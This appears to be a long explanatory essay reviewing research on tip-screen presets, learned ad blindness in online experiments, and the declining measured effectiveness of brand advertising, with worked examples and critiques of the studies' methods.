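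That comparison has a weakness, which Hoover (2020), in *Asking for Too Much?*, set out to fix. The two companies' screens also had different layouts, and Verifone's showed each tip in dollars as well as a percentage. In February 2011, CMT raised its presets to match Verifone's and left the layout alone. Hoover compared tips before and after the change, using Verifone's cabs to allow for anything else that changed in the meantime. The figures cover 2.6 million card payments for fares over $15:

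| | CMT, before | CMT, after | Verifone, before | Verifone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presets | 15%, 20%, 25% | 20%, 25%, 30% | 20%, 25%, 30% | 20%, 25%, 30% |
| Average tip | 16.0% | 17.3% | 17.0% | 17.3% |
| Riders who chose a preset | 64% | 50% | 46% | 49% |
| Riders who left no card tip | 5.2% | 5.3% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Tips rose by 1.3 percentage points in CMT's cabs and about 0.3 in Verifone's, so the new presets added roughly one point. After adjusting for differences between rides, Hoover estimates the gain at $0.58 a ride. The share of riders who left no tip barely changed, and the margin of error rules out a rise close to 2.8 points. Hoover's month-by-month estimates of that share are less steady, which leaves some doubt.

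Verifone's riders were still more likely to leave no tip after both companies suggested the same percentages, so something else about Verifone's screens or cabs probably explains most of the apparent backlash. Neither study had data on cash tips, so some of the riders who left nothing on the card may have tipped in cash.

Many riders stopped using the presets, but not to punish the driver. Those who entered their own amount gave slightly more than before, even counting those who entered zero. Among riders who chose a preset, the share choosing the lowest one rose from 44% to 74%. The lowest preset on the new menu had been the middle one on the old menu.

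Donkor studied the same change on ordinary city trips, which cost much less, and found a similar pattern. The average tip rose from 17.45% to 18.84%, and the share of riders leaving no tip stayed the same. The share tipping exactly 15% fell from 30% to 4%, so hardly any riders cared enough about giving 15% to calculate it themselves.

CMT raised its presets because it was losing business to Verifone, and it hoped drivers would earn more. Such competition can push presets up across an industry, even if each supplier would have been content with lower ones.

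### Effort and information

Donkor estimated how much riders would pay to avoid working out their own tip, and got an average of $0.92. Ignoring any guilt about tipping too little, consider a rider who would rather give 15% but sees 20% as the lowest button. On a $12 fare, pressing it costs an extra

(20% − 15%) × $12 = $0.60,

which is less than $0.92, so the rider presses it. On a $40 fare the extra cost is $2, so the rider enters another amount. Riders did use the presets less as fares rose. They also used them less when the fare was a multiple of $10, which makes percentages easy to calculate, and at those fares the estimated cost of choosing another amount was only about an eighteenth as large.

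Presets also inform people who don't know the custom. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Being prompted to tip more can influence you* (2022) describes Hoover's later work, which used the start and end of each ride to guess which riders were locals. Higher presets raised tips less among New York residents than among other riders. Late-night passengers, who were more likely to be tired or drunk, were 33% more likely to stick with a preset.

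These two influences should change differently as tip screens spread. A person who has seen hundreds of them has less to learn from the next one, but still finds it easier to press a button than to work out 15% of $11.85. The smaller effect on residents fits this, although residents and visitors also differ in ways other than their experience of taxis.

### Higher presets in apps

Almost everyone who pays for a taxi by card leaves a tip, but tips are easier to refuse in an app. In *The Effects of Tip Recommendations on Customer Tipping, Satisfaction, Repatronage, and Spending*, Alexander, Boone and Lynn (2021) randomly assigned tip menus to 24,637 customers of an app-based laundry service, who placed 94,571 orders. Higher suggested amounts raised the average tip among people who tipped but lowered the share who did. Hoover reports that replacing 5%, 10% and 15% with 15%, 20% and 25% cut that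 share by nine percentage points.

Resentment could explain the drop, but so could the lack of buttons for small tips. *Frictionless Gratitude* (AlKhazraji and Tolpa, 2026) shows in a theoretical model how a menu can eliminate small tips. Suppose someone wants to add 80 cents to a $10 order, and the choices are nothing, $1.50, $2 or $2.50. Anyone who doesn't bother to enter a custom amount must give almost twice as much as intended or nothing at all. Some will give more and others will give nothing, so fewer people tip and the remaining tips are larger, even if nobody is annoyed.

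Alexander and colleagues found that the menus made no difference to customers' satisfaction, how often they returned or how much they spent. But Warren, Hanson and Yuan (2021), in *Who's in Control?*, found that customers gave better ratings when the presets were lower. Two of the laundry researchers supplied their data, apparently from the same experiment. They argue that earlier work had not separated the level of the presets from other features, such as whether the menu showed dollars or percentages.

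A result found only by regrouping existing data deserves some caution, because there are many ways to regroup it. But Warren and colleagues also ran four new experiments, in which higher suggested amounts made people feel less in control and respond less favourably to the business. One woman in their preliminary survey of 30 people said a menu starting at 15% made her feel "the company is just trying to squeeze more money out of me".

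A menu of suggested tips also can't create a tipping custom by itself. Chandar, Gneezy and colleagues (2019) ran a field experiment on Uber covering more than 40 million trips. Riders tipped on just over 15% of them, and nearly 60% of people never tipped. In New York taxis, 97% of card payments included a tip. Donkor points out that taxi passengers tip in front of the driver, whereas Uber riders can tip privately after they get out, and that Uber did not offer tipping until 2017.

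### Has the spread of tip screens weakened them?

The effect of preset tips in taxis shows little sign of wearing off. Hoover's estimates of the gain in tips did not shrink over the ten months after CMT's change. In Donkor's figures, the share of riders choosing a preset rose. In the year after the change, 47% of riders in CMT's cabs chose one. In 2014, with the same three percentages, 59% did. By 2018, when the menu had five options from 10% to 30%, the share was 66%.

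The lower options probably contributed to the last increase, and the mix of riders may have changed as more people paid by card or moved to Uber. But if people had been learning to ignore presets as screens spread through the city's shops, the share should have fallen.

Survey results are gloomier. Omni Calculator's *Tip Survey* (2026) questioned 500 American adults in February, and 62% said they were asked to tip in more situations than two years earlier. Half disliked preset amounts, while a quarter liked them. Two thirds said they felt pressure to tip, especially if an employee could see the screen.

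According to the survey's headline, 40% of respondents avoid some businesses because of tip prompts, with 7% doing so very often, 19% sometimes and 14% occasionally. Some may also be remembering one irritating café and counting it as avoidance. Their answers about their own tipping don't suggest a widespread backlash, since 56% said they gave about the same as they used to, 22% said they were more generous and 20% said they gave less.

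The number of requests is also unlikely to cause fatigue. In the same survey, 77% of people said they were asked for a tip ten times a month or less, while a person can see ten cookie banners in an afternoon. When Omni Calculator asked what people disliked about tipping, the most common complaint was requests in places where tipping had not been expected, such as fast-food counters and shops.

Only 9% said that suggested amounts influenced how much they tipped. The taxi results make it hard to believe that so few people are influenced, although people may be right about their own behavior in some other settings.

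### What an average tip can hide

Cici (2026), in *I'm the chief growth officer at a payments app and I know*, analysed 89,068 tipped transactions from 2025 on JIM, an app for small businesses. The average tip was 15.46%. Tips for restaurants, fast food and transport mostly fell between 14% and 16%, while those for barbers and beauticians averaged 17%. Cici concludes that people are becoming more selective about tipping but are not giving it up.

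The figures can't establish either part of that conclusion. They leave out every sale without a tip, so they don't show what share of customers tipped. They also cover only one year. The average tip was $12.44, which at 15.46% implies bills of around $80, so we probably can't learn much from them about coffee counters, where people complain most. Cici also works for a company that sells payment services to the businesses concerned.

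Even complete records can mislead if the businesses in them change. Suppose that in restaurants 90% of customers tip and give 20% on average, while in coffee shops 30% tip and give 12%. Nobody's behaviour changes from one year to the next, but many more coffee shops install the payment company's screens:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant payments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coffee shop payments | 100 | 1,000 |
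| Share of all payments with a tip | 85% | 60% |
| Average tip, when there is one | 19.7% | 18.0% |
| Average tip, counting those who leave none | 16.7% | 10.8% |

In the second year, for example, 900 restaurant customers and 300 coffee shop customers tipped, which is 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%. The new screens brought in 270 more tips, and every restaurant worker earned as much as before. But the share of customers who tipped fell by 25 points, and a reporter could wrongly blame fatigue for the drop.

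An average can also hide a real fall in tipping. If a company signs up more barbers, its average may hold steady while tips fall in every restaurant. To distinguish a change in behaviour from a change in the mix of businesses, an analyst has to follow the same businesses over time and report the share of customers who tip separately from the size of their tips.

AlKhazraji and Tolpa cite research by Michael Lynn showing that restaurant customers tipped less often during the Covid years but gave more when they did. An average tip across all customers would have hidden these opposite changes. People also switched to takeaway and delivery during that period, so the finding isn't evidence about tip screens alone.

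Tracking the same businesses over time still misses customers who stop coming because of the screen, since they no longer appear in the records. If they were the least willing to tip, their absence would raise the share of customers who tip, making the screen look more successful even though it had driven people away.

Presets might also appear to lose their effect once they have changed the customary tip. AlKhazraji and Tolpa start from a model by the economist Ofer Azar, in which the customary tip in each period is the average tip from the period before. If presets raise tips from 15% to 18% in enough places, people come to regard 18% as normal and give it without being prompted. A new trial of an 18% preset would then find no effect, because the control group would already be giving that much. A firm that dropped its presets might lose nothing, even though presets had created the custom.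 No study has tested this directly.

### When people push back

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in 1966. It holds that people who feel their freedom is threatened can restore it by doing the opposite of what someone wants, or by asserting themselves later in some other way. Warren and colleagues apply this idea to tipping. A customer who feels forced to give 20% may give it, then leave a bad review or never come back.

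*Tip Pressure Might Work in the Moment*, an article in The Ann Arbor Independent by researchers who study tipping, reports that customers tip similar amounts whether or not they have privacy, but those who feel watched are less likely to return. A trial that compared only the tips would miss this kind of reactance.

Knowing about a nudge does not seem to be enough to provoke reactance. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical form about their end-of-life medical care, with some answers already selected. They told people about these defaults either before they chose or afterwards, with a chance to revise. The defaults still influenced their choices. Bruns and colleagues, in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), found much the same with donations to climate protection, even when they explained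 what the default was for.

These experiments fit Sunstein's judgement that reactance is rare. His essay gives more weight to two other reasons nudges fail: strong existing preferences, and "counternudges" from someone who wants the opposite result. But the experiments may understate the risk of reactance at a shop counter, because nobody in them stood to profit from the default. A customer facing a tip screen can easily suspect that the business wants someone else to pay its staff.

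The setting seems to matter more than awareness. Washington State University's *Study* (2025) describes an experiment with 414 people on tip requests in places that had not traditionally asked for tips. People who were asked for a tip felt worse, were less convinced that it was deserved and were less satisfied with their purchase. They tended to be more satisfied when they could see staff making an effort. Taxi passengers watch the driver work, which may help explain why higher presets caused so little trouble in taxis.

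So far, the evidence for reactance to tip screens is strongest when the menu leaves out the amount a person considers fair, when an employee is watching, or when the customer can't see what the tip is for. Reactance appears mainly in customers' moods, ratings and plans to return. It has been much less likely to lower the total amount people tip, and in taxis, where the records are best, higher presets increased that total.

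## Search advertisements: measuring how users learn to ignore them

People can ignore an advertisement on a web page, unlike a tip screen, which holds up a payment until the customer responds. Many believe that web users have learned to ignore advertisements, and they usually cite the click rate, the number of clicks per hundred times an advertisement appears. Reportedly, more than 40% of people who saw one of the first banners in 1994 clicked on it, while a typical banner now gets well under one click per hundred appearances. Habituation is only one possible cause of that fall.

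Websites also changed where they put banners. Suppose a page has one banner at the top, which 1% of visitors click, and the owner adds four at the bottom, which get 0.1% each. The average click rate falls to

(1% + 4 × 0.1%) / 5 = 0.28%,

although visitors click the top banner as often as before and total clicks have risen. The audience changed too, from enthusiasts trying something new to almost everyone. Cheap space attracted worse advertisements, and fraudsters wrote programs that load pages nobody sees.

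Even a change of layout can change click rates substantially. PPC Land's *AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8% in first randomized study* describes a 1,065-person experiment on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. When a summary appeared, clicks on the ordinary links fell by 39.8%. Those links were not advertisements, and people had not grown more used to them.

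To isolate learning, researchers have to show people the same advertisements and vary only what those people saw before. Google did this with search advertisements, the paid links that appear with search results. *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* (Kinni, 2024) reports that search is the world's largest advertising channel, with revenue expected to pass $300 billion in 2024. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls a learned fall in people's readiness to click "ads blindness" and a learned rise "ads sightedness".

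### Showing two groups the same advertisements

If Google shows one group more advertisements for three months, that group's click rate will differ from the control group's for two reasons. The extra advertisements are different ones in different places, and the people may have changed. Hohnhold and his colleagues explain in a blog post, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, that the change in people often has a much smaller effect than the change in advertisements. A new season or a software update can shift the effect of the advertisements by more than the entire effect of the change in people, and the team found no reliable way to adjust for this statistically.

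They changed the design of the experiment instead:

1. Both groups see the usual advertisements, to check that they click equally often.
2. For weeks or months, one group sees something different, such as more advertisements, while the other sees the usual ones.
3. Both groups see the same advertisements again.

Any difference in clicking at the third stage must come from what people learned during the second. But the researchers get no result until the end, typically after about three months.

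A further group lets them follow the learning as it happens. Each day they draw a new random set of people from a large pool that nearly always sees the usual advertisements, and show them the changed ones for that day only. These people and the long-exposed group get the same treatment on the same day, in the same season and with the same software. They differ only in their past. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, write the comparison as a formula:

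learned change = (long-exposed click rate − one-day click rate) / one-day click rate.

Invented figures show why the extra group is worth the trouble:

| Click rate per advertisement | First week | Twelfth week |
|---|---|---|
| Usual number of advertisements | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| More advertisements, for one day only | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| More advertisements, every day | 3.0% | 3.2% |

Perhaps the twelfth week falls just before Christmas, when everyone clicks more. Someone who looked only at the bottom row would think that people had become keener on advertisements. The formula gives

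(3.2 − 3.4) / 3.4 ≈ −6%,

so they had in fact learned to ignore some of them.

In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) propose a simpler method that they use at Microsoft. It leaves out the one-day group and compares how much the two permanent groups changed. In the example, this gives (3.2 − 3.0) − (5.5 − 5.0) = −0.3 percentage points, which overstates the true loss of 0.2 because Christmas affected the two pages differently. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but think large distortions are rare, and their method can detect smaller changes with the same number of people.

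Both methods have trouble keeping people in their groups. Google identified users by their cookies, so anyone who deleted them could be assigned to another group, which makes the groups harder to compare. People who keep their cookies for three months may also be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that the quality of the advertisements predicted what people learned, and that it is hard to see why quality would predict an error caused by cookies.

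### Learning in both directions

Researchers tracked ten changes to the number or ranking of Google's advertisements. People became less willing to click after some changes and more willing after others. In all ten cases, their willingness changed quickly at first and then levelled off, at about the same speed.

The direction depended on the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked. Hohnhold and colleagues measured quality by how relevant an advertisement was to the search and how good its landing page (the page it linked to) was. Tolomei (2015) also found that a bad experience after a click made people less likely to click on advertisements later, in *Promoting Positive Post-Click Experience for In-Stream Yahoo Gemini Users*.

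Habituation alone would not produce this result, because it can only weaken a response. Google's users seem to have learned what an average advertisement was worth to them and paid attention accordingly. Anderson and de Palma assume the same about households in their model of junk mail.

The advertisements also came from many separate companies. If a shoe shop's advertisement leads to a useless page, the next company's advertisement gets fewer clicks, even if its page is excellent. Shaw feared this kind of damage from booking sites' scarcity messages. In Google's experiments, it spread between companies that used the same format on the same page. The experiments didn't test whether it spreads to other websites, let alone to hospital letters.

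The learned changes were modest. The largest figure comes from a later reduction in the number of advertisements shown on phones. The click rate rose by up to about 20% among the people who had been shown fewer advertisements for the longest time. Part of that rise was immediate, because the remaining advertisements were better, so learning raised the click rate by less than 20%.

Slow learning is easy to miss even when it matters. If half of the eventual change took 40 days (an invented figure), a two-week trial would catch only

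1 − 0.5^(14/40) ≈ 22% of it.

Most online experiments last two weeks or less, according to a 2019 survey of 13 organisations cited in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The one-week test of cookie banner frequency would have missed even more.

### Does the number of advertisements matter by itself?

*Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the Google paper, explains that showing more advertisements usually lowers their average quality, because the site has to use worse ones to fill the extra spaces. That drop in quality could cause blindness even if the number of advertisements had no effect of its own.

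LinkedIn tried to separate the immediate effect of ad spacing from what members learn over time. Its app normally left a gap of at least six items between advertisements in a member's feed. For three months, Yan and colleagues set gaps of three to nine items for groups of about a million members each. They compared each group with members who got the same gap on a random 0.42% of occasions and the normal gap otherwise. Members with the shortest gap learned to click less, and those with the longest gap learned to click more.

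The learned effects were again much smaller than the immediate ones, though most were still growing after three months. People who seldom used LinkedIn took longer to change, which is expected if learning depends on how many advertisements a person has seen. Yan and colleagues say they held quality constant by using the same software to choose advertisements for every group. But a member who sees twice as many advertisements may still get some that are less relevant, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out quality as the cause.

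### Half as many advertisements on phones

Google's revenue from search advertising is a product of six terms, in a formula from the 2015 paper that Gwern's *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* reproduces:

revenue = users × tasks per user × searches per task × advertisements per search × clicks per advertisement × price per click.

A short trial of more advertisements measures the rise in the fourth term but only part of the eventual fall in the fifth. Suppose a page carries 50% more advertisements and the click rate on each immediately drops by 25%. Total clicks rise by 12.5%, since 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125. If people then learn to click 15% less, the company gets about 4% fewer clicks than it did originally, since 1.125 × 0.85 ≈ 0.96.

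Google acted on these findings. In 2011 it changed how it ranked advertisements to account for their long-term effect on users, which gave more weight to people's satisfaction after a click. It then cut the number of search advertisements on phones by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

Gwern thinks that the cut must also have made people search much more. If the number of advertisements halved and the click rate rose by only 18%, keeping revenue level would take

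1 / (0.5 × 1.18) ≈ 1.7 times as many searches.

This inference is shaky because the 18% comes from one of several reductions, while the 50% is the total for all of them. The calculation also assumes that the price per click stayed the same. Google's team found no statistically significant learned change in the number of users or in how many tasks each person brought to the site.

Google controlled the whole page, so it lost future clicks if users learned to ignore advertisements. This gave it a reason to show restraint that separate senders lack. An individual advertiser with a poor landing page loses very little, because most of the lost clicks would have gone to other companies. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* found a similar loss at Yahoo, where people avoided the front page after seeing intrusive advertisements on it. Google ranked advertisers partly on what happens after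 the click, which made them bear some of the loss they caused, much as Anderson and de Palma's small tax on junk mail would.

Nobody has that control over the web as a whole, though browsers have some. *Looking Back On Ads* describes how Google's Chrome browser blocks advertisements on sites that annoy visitors more than an agreed standard allows. It also points out that Google has a conflict of interest because it sells advertising on other companies' websites. Banks, charities and government agencies that nudge the same person don't share a page, and nobody enforces a common standard on them.

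### Nine years without advertisements

People who ignore advertisements may still find them a nuisance. Facebook can measure how much users mind them because, since 2013, it has randomly assigned some new users to a group that sees no advertisements in the main feed. By 2022 the group made up 0.5% of all users. Its members don't know they are in it, and they still see a few advertisements elsewhere, such as in videos.

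Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed about 53,000 users in 13 countries, some from this group and some who saw advertisements as usual. They offered each person a sum of between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and carried out a random 2% of the choices. The 2024 working paper puts the median price at $31.95 without advertisements and $31.04 with them. Collis and colleagues also divide the results by how long people had used Facebook:

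| | No advertisements | Advertisements | Difference | 95% range of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $31.95 | $31.04 | −$0.91 | −$3.06 to $1.25 |
| Newest third of users | $23.92 | $21.64 | −$2.29 | −$5.25 to $0.68 |
| Middle third | $32.78 | $30.71 | −$2.08 | −$6.16 to $2.01 |
| Longest-standing third | $44.65 | $46.29 | +$1.64 | −$4.04 to $7.31 |

None of the differences is distinguishable from zero, and resentment shows no sign of building up over the years. The study would probably have detected a true overall difference above $3.18, about 10% of the value. But people shown advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this may be because advertisements lead people to other sites.

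People may put so little value on being free of advertisements because they have learned to ignore them, and an advertisement they scroll past without noticing hardly bothers them. Or useful advertisements may make up for irritating ones. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and with only two groups it can't show what would happen if Facebook doubled the number of advertisements. It also reached only current users, so it missed anyone who had left because of advertisements. But the two groups had been members for similar lengths of time, which suggests that few people had. Four of the seven researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

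Some websites do seem to lose visitors when they show advertisements. Gwern switched a banner advertisement on a personal website on and off in random two-day blocks for most of 2017, and estimated that showing it to everyone would cut traffic by 14%. This is only one site, and about 60% of its visitors already blocked advertisements, so its readers may be unusually hostile to them.

### Longer experiments on music, feeds and notifications

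Advertisements that people can't skip over may do more harm over time. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of advertisements played to almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, an American internet radio service. After 21 months, the number of advertisements affected listening three times as much as a one-month trial would have shown. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, with over seven million users, in which listening took more than a year to settle. Listeners can't ignore a spoken advertisement as easily as Facebook users can glance past one on a screen, which may be why the two services got such different results.

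*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the number and quality of Facebook advertisements among 1,810 Americans who installed a browser extension. For one group, the extension cut the number of advertisements by 82%. Time on Facebook rose by only 6% over six weeks, and the broader effect on use remained small after 19 weeks.

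For another group, the extension replaced each advertisement with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Clicks fell sharply, and in the long run people spent 13% less time on the site. Showing people badly matched advertisements changed their use of Facebook more than removing most advertisements did, which supports Google's emphasis on quality. The fall in clicks doesn't measure ad blindness, though, because the two groups were still seeing different advertisements when the researchers counted clicks.

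Notifications are closer to nudges, and companies have tested a few of them for a year or more. Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 specialists, mostly from large online platforms, to compare what they knew about long-run effects. Most agreed that effects often change in size but seldom in direction. For example, in 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months.

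Pinterest tested a badge, a mark on the app's icon that signals something new. The badge raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later, so a short trial would have overstated its lasting effect almost threefold. Without a new group of users seeing the badge for the first time each day, we can't tell how much of the decline came from users learning to ignore it.

Facebook's notification test was a rare case in which the initial effect reversed. When Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them, they spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they were spending more time there than the control group. Facebook could justify waiting for that gain because it would keep much of the benefit.

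## Brand advertising: did it lose force as it multiplied?

Google could measure what its users had learned about advertisements because it controlled which ones they saw. Nobody has that control over brand advertising as a whole, so the claim that it weakened as it spread rests on advertising elasticities, which researchers have estimated since the 1960s. A brand with an elasticity of 0.1 sells about 1% more when it advertises 10% more.

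An elasticity allows for ordinary diminishing returns. Suppose a brand sells a million units a year with 100 advertisements, and its elasticity is 0.1. One more advertisement is a 1% increase, so it raises sales by 0.1%, or about 1,000 units. If the brand later runs 200 advertisements with the same elasticity, a 1% increase takes two more advertisements, and each adds only about 500 units. An additional advertisement has about half the effect it had before because the brand is advertising more, but the elasticity hasn't changed. If the elasticity fell, something else must have weakened the advertising, possibly other companies' advertisements.

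### The falling average

In 1984, Assmus, Farley and Lehmann pooled the published estimates and found an average short-term elasticity of 0.22, counting only sales in the same period as the advertising. In 2011, Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch pooled 872 estimates from 57 studies in *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* and found 0.12, while Henningsen and colleagues found 0.09.

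The apparent steady decline in these averages is compatible with the finding in the 872-estimate paper, a 2009 draft, that the average elasticity was "relatively stable over the last four decades". Each review pooled different studies, so a later review can produce a lower average even if advertising worked equally well throughout.

In the journal version, Sethuraman and colleagues reported that advertising elasticities had fallen over time. They used 751 estimates and left out advertising aimed at businesses. The smaller sample may explain why the conclusion changed, though other revisions could have contributed. If removing about a seventh of the estimates was enough to produce the decline, then the decline is weak evidence that advertising became less effective.

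Tracking the same brands with one method gives a better test. Among 150 British grocery brands between 1993 and 2010, the estimated advertising elasticity fell, but not by enough to distinguish from no change. The same data clearly showed shoppers becoming more sensitive to price, so the data could reveal a large change in behaviour.

### Correcting the average

Publication bias, which inflated the published effects of nudges, also affects advertising research. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, tried to remove it from 538 elasticities reported in 40 studies. They went through these steps:

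1. They took a plain average, as the earlier reviews had done.
2. They gave more weight to precise estimates (those with a small standard error), which selective publication inflates less.
3. They increased that weight further.
4. They fitted a line showing how the reported elasticity rises with the standard error, and followed it down to a standard error of zero. This gives the elasticity they would expect from a perfectly precise study.

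| | Short-term elasticity | Long-term elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| More weight on precise estimates | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Still more weight on precise estimates | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| Expected from a perfectly precise study | 0.0008 | 0.03 |
| Standard error of that last figure | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Number of estimates | 496 | 42 |

The line for short-term elasticities is

reported elasticity = 0.0008 + 1.90 × standard error.

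A study with a standard error of 0.05, which is about average, would therefore report an elasticity of about 0.096, and a study ten times as precise would report about 0.010. The slope of 1.90 is not far below the slope of about 2.34 that would result if advertising had no effect and researchers reported only significant positive results.

The selection seems to begin before papers reach a journal, because unpublished papers reported slightly larger elasticities than published ones. Korkames and colleagues suggest that researchers assume advertising must raise sales, so they discard small or negative results as mistakes.

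The plain average is clearly too high, but the corrected figures are less certain, and neither differs reliably from zero. The long-term figure is based on only 42 estimates, and it fell from 0.03 to 0.0008 when the researchers added more estimates, including some for whole product categories. Another correction, which kept only studies large enough to detect a typical effect, gave 0.02 for the short term and 0.05 for the long term.

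The line also can't show why precise studies find smaller effects. Perhaps they tend to cover mature brands whose advertising really has less effect. Korkames and colleagues adjusted for up to 25 differences between studies, including the product's life-cycle stage, and the link between effect size and standard error remained. With these adjustments, they estimated that most elasticities were between 0.003 and 0.10, depending on the product and the medium.

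### Did advertising become more effective?

Korkames and colleagues conclude that the averages fell because reviewers' methods improved, and that advertising itself became more effective. Their evidence for the first claim is convincing, since they reduced the average from 0.09 to 0.0008 without changing the data, but their evidence that advertising became more effective is much weaker.

They estimate that elasticities rose by 0.00004 a year and say that this may amount to 0.02 over the 50-year history of the research. But

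50 × 0.00004 = 0.002,

a tenth of the figure they give. They don't state a margin of error alongside the trend. A rise of 0.002 is tiny beside the reported average of 0.09, so the estimates show no sign of a large decline but little evidence of improvement either.

They also point out that internet advertising, the newest medium, has the highest elasticity. This holds in their preferred model, where the internet adds 0.05 to an elasticity and television adds 0.004. But in another of their models, television adds 0.09 and the internet only 0.01. In the larger sample, television is slightly ahead in the most detailed model, and both media are left out of the simpler ones because neither makes enough difference.

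People may still get used to advertisements even if internet advertising is the most effective kind. If every medium works best when it is new and companies keep moving to newer media, the average elasticity could hold steady while each medium becomes less effective. A tipping app's average can mislead in the same way when the mix of businesses using it changes.

### Television advertising for 288 brands

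Any pool of published studies may be missing results that were never published. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) avoided this problem in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* by applying one method to 288 brands of American packaged goods and reporting every result.

Companies tend to advertise when and where they expect to sell more, so simply comparing sales with and without advertising would overstate its effect. But companies buy as much as 80% of their television time well in advance, then fill in with whatever slots stations have left, so whether an advertisement runs in Denver or Dallas in a given week is partly an accident. Shapiro and colleagues used this variation to compare sales at the same shop in weeks with more and less advertising, after adjusting for prices, the season and national trends. They counted effects on sales for up to a year.

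The average advertising elasticity was 0.023 and the median 0.014, compared with more than 0.15 in earlier reviews of long-term effects. Two thirds of the individual estimates were not distinguishable from zero. For more than 80% of the brands, the last advertisements bought in a week cost more than they earned.

Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may believe research that overstates advertising's returns, or may fear for their careers if they reveal that the advertising doesn't pay. Congestion can make advertising less profitable, but it wouldn't explain the losses by itself, because a company that understood its own returns would cut back until the last advertisement paid for itself.

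The study may also contain the best hint of a real decline. In randomised experiments it cites from 1982 to 1988, cable television companies showed some households more advertisements than others. Across 141 brands, the average elasticity for established products was 0.05, about twice the later figure. Selective publication is unlikely to explain the difference, since Shapiro and colleagues reported all their results and are almost certain that the earlier researchers had not selected theirs. But the brands and methods differed, and each experiment had at most about 3,000 households, too few to measure such small effects well. Even if elasticities did halve, the comparison can't show whether more advertising caused it, because viewers also gained more channels and easier ways to skip the breaks.

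### When rivals advertise in the same week

Researchers can isolate the effect of other advertisers by comparing a brand's results in weeks when its rivals advertise heavily with its results in weeks when they advertise less. Bonfrer, Danaher and Dhar did this for seven laundry detergents and 18 breakfast cereals in *The Effect of Competitive Advertising Interference on Sales for Packaged Goods* (2004). They matched a year of sales at 86 Chicago supermarkets with the advertisements local television stations showed in 1991.

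They measured the competition a brand faced in a week by multiplying the share of its rivals that advertised by those rivals' total advertising in rating points. One rating point means that 1% of households were watching when an advertisement ran.

The elasticity for detergents was 0.035 when no rival advertised and 0.019 at the average level of competition, a drop of almost half. For cereals, which had more brands, it fell by about 80%. The number of rivals mattered as well as the amount they advertised. The table shows the model's results for a detergent with 50 rating points of its own advertising:

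| Rivals advertising | Their total rating points | Sales compared with a typical week |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 150 | +2.8% |
| 3 | 150 | +5.1% |
| 6 | 50 | +6.4% |

In the journal version, Danaher, Bonfrer and Dhar (2008) add that having one more rival advertise often does more harm than having the existing rivals advertise more heavily.

Bonfrer and colleagues concluded that brands were advertising too much. If all seven detergent brands advertised equally in the same week, each brand's sales would peak at 15 rating points. The average brand used 36. They calculated that sales were 6.4% lower than they would have been if every brand had used 15.

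That last figure seems doubtful, because households don't wash more clothes when detergent companies advertise less. For all seven brands to sell 6.4% more, the extra sales would have to come from powders, other brands or other shops, or from people using more detergent per wash. The model doesn't seem to separate two ways in which a rival's advertising can hurt a brand.

### Losing attention or losing customers

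A rival's advertisement can make people less likely to notice or remember a brand's own advertisement, which is congestion. Or it can persuade the brand's customers to switch, which economists call business stealing. Suppose brands A and B each sell 500 units when neither advertises. The table shows how many units A sells if only one of these effects is at work:

| Who advertises | Business stealing only | Congestion only |
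|---|---|---|
| Neither | 500 | 500 |
| Only A | 550 | 550 |
| Only B | 450 | 500 |
| Both | 500 | 525 |

With business stealing, advertising raises A's sales by 50 units whether or not B advertises. Sales go from 500 to 550 if B doesn't advertise, and from 450 to 500 if B does, so when both advertise, B's advertising cancels A's gain. With congestion, A's advertising brings in 50 new customers if B doesn't advertise but only 25 if B does, because people pay less attention to each advertisement.

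The 2004 model had no separate term for the direct effect of rivals' advertising on a brand's sales. Under business stealing, A's sales without advertising would be 500 when B doesn't advertise and 450 when B does, but a model like that would use the average, 475, in both cases. It would then attribute 75 units to A's advertising when B doesn't advertise and 25 when B does. The estimated elasticity would fall by two thirds even though A's advertising added 50 units each time. The detergent and cereal results may therefore reflect a good deal of business stealing.

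Bonfrer and colleagues cite evidence that rivals' advertising cancels out. Metwally studied the two leading brands in each of six Australian product categories between 1960 and 1976. In five categories, the brands responded to each other's advertising, and the effects tended to cancel. Many companies also set their share of a category's advertising to match their share of its sales, so when one spends more, the others follow.

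Some congestion is probably real too. In laboratory experiments, people remember an advertisement less well if they also see advertisements for competing brands. One experiment found that seeing more unrelated advertisements also made people forget brand names, but another found no such effect. Similarity seems to matter, as it may have for the Italian customers who ignored a water report that looked just like their energy reports.

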